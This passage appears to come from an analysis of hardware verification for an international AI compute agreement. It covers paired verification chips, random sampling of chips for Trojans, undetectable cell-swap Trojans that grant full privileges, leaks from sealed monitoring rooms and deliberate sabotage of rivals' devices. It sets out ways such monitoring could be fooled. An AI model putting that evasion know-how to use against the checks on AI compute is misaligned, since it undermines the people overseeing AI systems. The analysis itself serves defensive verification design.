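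The practical gaps are a bigger problem. The draft aims for a system that the parties could install within weeks or months, using existing components. But nobody has built the hardwired filter that would strip hidden messages from the network traffic, and the draft leaves open how to install the taps securely or supply them with power. It is also unclear who would decide whether a mismatch was cheating or a software bug. Training is harder to monitor than ordinary use, because the AI chips exchange far more data with each other during training. The taps would have to handle that traffic, or the monitored area would have to grow, perhaps to include the whole cluster.

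Leaks from the sealed room could be very damaging, because American computers there would process Chinese models and customer data. Even a deliberate fault reveals one bit of information, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. These problems look solvable, and although solving them all within months seems optimistic, the scheme could still easily be ready before the fab.

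### Two chips that must agree

Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could avoid sharing a factory by each designing and making a verification chip to the same specification. Each AI device would carry one chip from each bloc. All data would pass through both chips, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A Trojan in one chip couldn't produce a false certificate unless the other chip produced the same false output. States outside both blocs could trust the pair as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude. The second chip might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

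Aarne and Petrie leave out the engineering details. Some outputs couldn't match, because each chip would have its own secret key and generate its own random numbers. For certificates, a simple solution would be for each chip to sign separately and for inspectors to accept only certificates with both signatures. The device would then need no extra part to compare the outputs.

The parties would still need a comparator if the chips had to stop a forbidden computation or prevent data from leaking. Whoever controlled the comparator could ignore one of the chips, so it would have to sit inside a secure enclosure that both blocs trusted. The parties would need an enclosure even without a comparator, because someone could otherwise rewire the device and feed both chips the same false measurements.

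Aarne and Petrie think the blocs could put one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc, so that an intruder would have to defeat both. This would be awkward to build, because the roughly one kilowatt of heat from a leading AI chip would have to escape through both layers. Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for its rival's AI chips, which would give it a strong incentive to make them hard to break into. They don't recommend the same swap for the verification chip, because the bloc that made it could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict its rival's AI chips.

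The enclosure is a weak argument for the organization's fab. A chip made there would need one too, and a chip factory doesn't make most of an enclosure's parts.

Pairing makes breakdowns more common. If each chip had a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, about 5,000 of five million devices would lock every year with one chip each, and about 10,000 with two. A bloc could also shut down its rival's data centres by making its chips disagree on purpose, though it would shut down its own too unless it could choose which devices to affect. The parties would need a quick procedure for replacing a failed pair, and perhaps a delay before the device locked.

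### Buying chips and opening a few

The simplest alternative is to order verification chips from an ordinary foundry and inspect a random sample. The illustrative order of five million chips would take a mid-sized fab less than a week, and the foundry already has its process, machines and staff.

An inspector delayers a chip by removing one layer at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. Companies already do this to find faults and to prove that a rival copied their design. It destroys the chip, so the inspector can never look inside the ones that go into use. If the parties open a share p of all the chips, and n of the chips contain a Trojan, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

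1 − (1 − p)^n

A footnote in Aarne and Petrie's report mistakenly calls this the chance of sampling none of them. The table shows the chance if the parties open 1 in 1,000 chips, as the report suggests, or 5,000 chips in total. It also shows how many they would have to open for a 95% chance.

| Altered chips | Chance of sampling at least one at 1 in 1,000 | Chips to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
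| 1,000 | 63% | 15,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 148,000 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.3 million |

Sampling is therefore likely to catch a Trojan in the original masks, which would appear in a large share of the chips, but unlikely to catch one that a saboteur adds by using an altered mask for a single wafer. A lithography machine might print about 30 chips of this size at each exposure. If the altered mask put the Trojan in only one of those 30, about 31 working chips from the wafer would contain it, and the parties would have a 3% chance of sampling one.

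These figures also assume that the inspector recognises every Trojan he sees. If he misses half of those, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 falls from 63% to 39%.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to speed up inspection. Inspectors could photograph only the part of a chip that matters for security, or use microscopes with several beams. They could also take many copies of the chip, strip each one down to a different layer, and photograph all the layers at once. This last method works for a Trojan present in every copy. But if only one copy contains the Trojan, and the change is visible in one of 30 layers, the inspectors have a 1 in 30 chance of photographing the right layer of that copy. To catch the rare alterations that sampling already tends to miss, they would have to photograph every layer of every chip they opened.

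The software stored permanently in a chip could also be malicious. Baker and colleagues point out that such software can report falsely on itself, so the inspectors may have to photograph the memory that holds it and read out the bits. They also note that the parties would need a way to revoke stolen secret keys.

A party's task is easier when it operates the hardware itself. According to Baker and colleagues, it can buy from a supplier it trusts, or run the same computation on machines from several suppliers and compare the answers. This is roughly what happens in Cankaya's sealed room. A party doesn't have this advantage when it relies on a verification chip attached to a rival's AI hardware, because the rival has daily physical access to the chip.

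### Changes a microscope may miss

A saboteur with access to the design files could swap one ready-made cell from the foundry's library for another of the same width. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an inspector would notice the swap. The test used electron-microscope images, published in 2023, of four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm.

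The images show each chip from the back. The researchers compared cells by the positions of their vias, vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots. For each type of cell, they combined images of 50 examples to remove noise. They then scored the similarity of every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions, with a score of 1 meaning that all the vias matched.

Five pairs had a score of 1 at 28 nm, one at 40 nm, one at 90 nm and none at 65 nm. The average score was about 0.5 at 28 nm and between 0.35 and 0.37 at the other nodes. Most of the closest pairs had opposite functions. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged and an inverter reverses it, but at 28 nm some of them look the same from the back. Sharper images wouldn't help tell a pair apart if the vias are in identical places.

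To show what a saboteur could do with this, Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of a small open processor called Ibex. Swapping two cells at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor give every program full privileges. They simulated the change but didn't manufacture the chips. A similar swap might make a verification chip accept a new rule that nobody had approved.

The demonstration Trojan was crude, and an ordinary test that tried a forbidden operation would expose it. A Trojan that waited for a secret trigger would be much harder to find by testing, but it would require swapping many more cells, some of which might be visible.

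The designer can remedy this by telling the layout software not to use the cells that have a double. A saboteur could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer look like any cell that belonged in the design. At 28 nm, excluding nine types of cell made the Ibex design only 0.013% larger and increased its power use by only 0.022%. The researchers' improved detection method also found all the altered cells that other researchers had planted in the four chips, though it raised many false alarms at 65 nm.

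The parties should adopt this remedy wherever they make the chip. They could check a library directly from the foundry's layout files, which is easier if the design kit is open, as IHP's is. They shouldn't assume 130 nm is safe, because the study didn't cover that node and the 90 nm library had an indistinguishable pair.

Dorschel and colleagues considered only saboteurs who swap one cell for another from the same library. A malicious foundry could instead change the impurities in a few transistors without altering their shapes. Special microscope techniques can reveal such changes, but using them across a whole chip would be slow and expensive. Observers inside the fab may be more useful than photographs against this threat, because someone has to change an implantation mask or setting.

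### Processors older than the agreement

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they want to confirm that an object is a real warhead. The owner won't let them see the radiation measurements, which could reveal the design, so an electronic device has to analyse the measurements and show only a yes or no. The inspectors fear that the device will show a false result, and the owner fears that it will store secrets.

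In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser proposed building such a device around a processor from the 1970s. Their prototype used the 6502, the processor in the Apple II. Whoever made a 6502 decades ago could hardly have planned to cheat in a warhead inspection, because nobody had yet imagined one that would use the chip. The 6502 also has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to examine with an ordinary microscope. The idea still attracts interest, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) cites their paper.

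A vintage processor such as the 6502 would make a poor verification chip because it has no protected memory for a secret key and no defence against voltage glitches. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap on an AI server would have to handle about 100 gigabytes a second. A 6502 runs at about a million cycles a second, so even at one byte per cycle it would be 100,000 times too slow.

An old processor might be good enough to read a power meter or to show the final yes or no from a sealed room. The supply of old chips is limited, but the parties would need only a few for these tasks. Newly made copies wouldn't offer the same protection, since their maker would know about the agreement. Someone could also put a modern chip into an old package, so the parties should buy the processors from many sellers and open some of them to check.

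### Where an owned fab would still help

A jointly owned fab has the clearest advantage when a few altered chips could do serious harm. Sampling would probably miss them, but observers in the fab could watch every mask change. Observers could in principle do this at a commercial foundry too, but its other customers wouldn't want foreign officials near their designs. Using paired chips would also make it harder to cheat with a few altered chips, so the fab's advantage matters most if the parties don't want to put two chips in every device.

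Some sites may also be unsuitable for Cankaya's system. A government might refuse foreign cameras and guards at a military data centre but accept a sealed device that inspectors examine once a year. Paired chips could also be used in such a device, provided the enclosure was good enough.

The comparator in a paired device is another candidate, because both blocs have to trust it. It could be very small. If it measured 4 mm², a 200 mm wafer would yield about 6,100 working comparators, and five million would take about 820 wafers. But a circuit that only compares two signals could probably use a process much older than 130 nm, with features that any party could inspect under an ordinary microscope. The parties might then be willing to buy it from a commercial supplier.

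States without their own chip factories have a different reason to want the fab. If they don't trust the United States or China, they could use its processors for the third set of computers in each sealed room. If these rooms needed 100,000 processors in total, at 25 mm² each, the fab would have to process about 107 wafers, or five lots. At the earlier guess of $59 million a year, six years of upkeep would cost about $3,500 per processor, excluding the building and machines. It would be cheaper to buy processors from a country that most of the parties trust, and to accept that the United States and China would have to collude through their computers to deceive everyone else.
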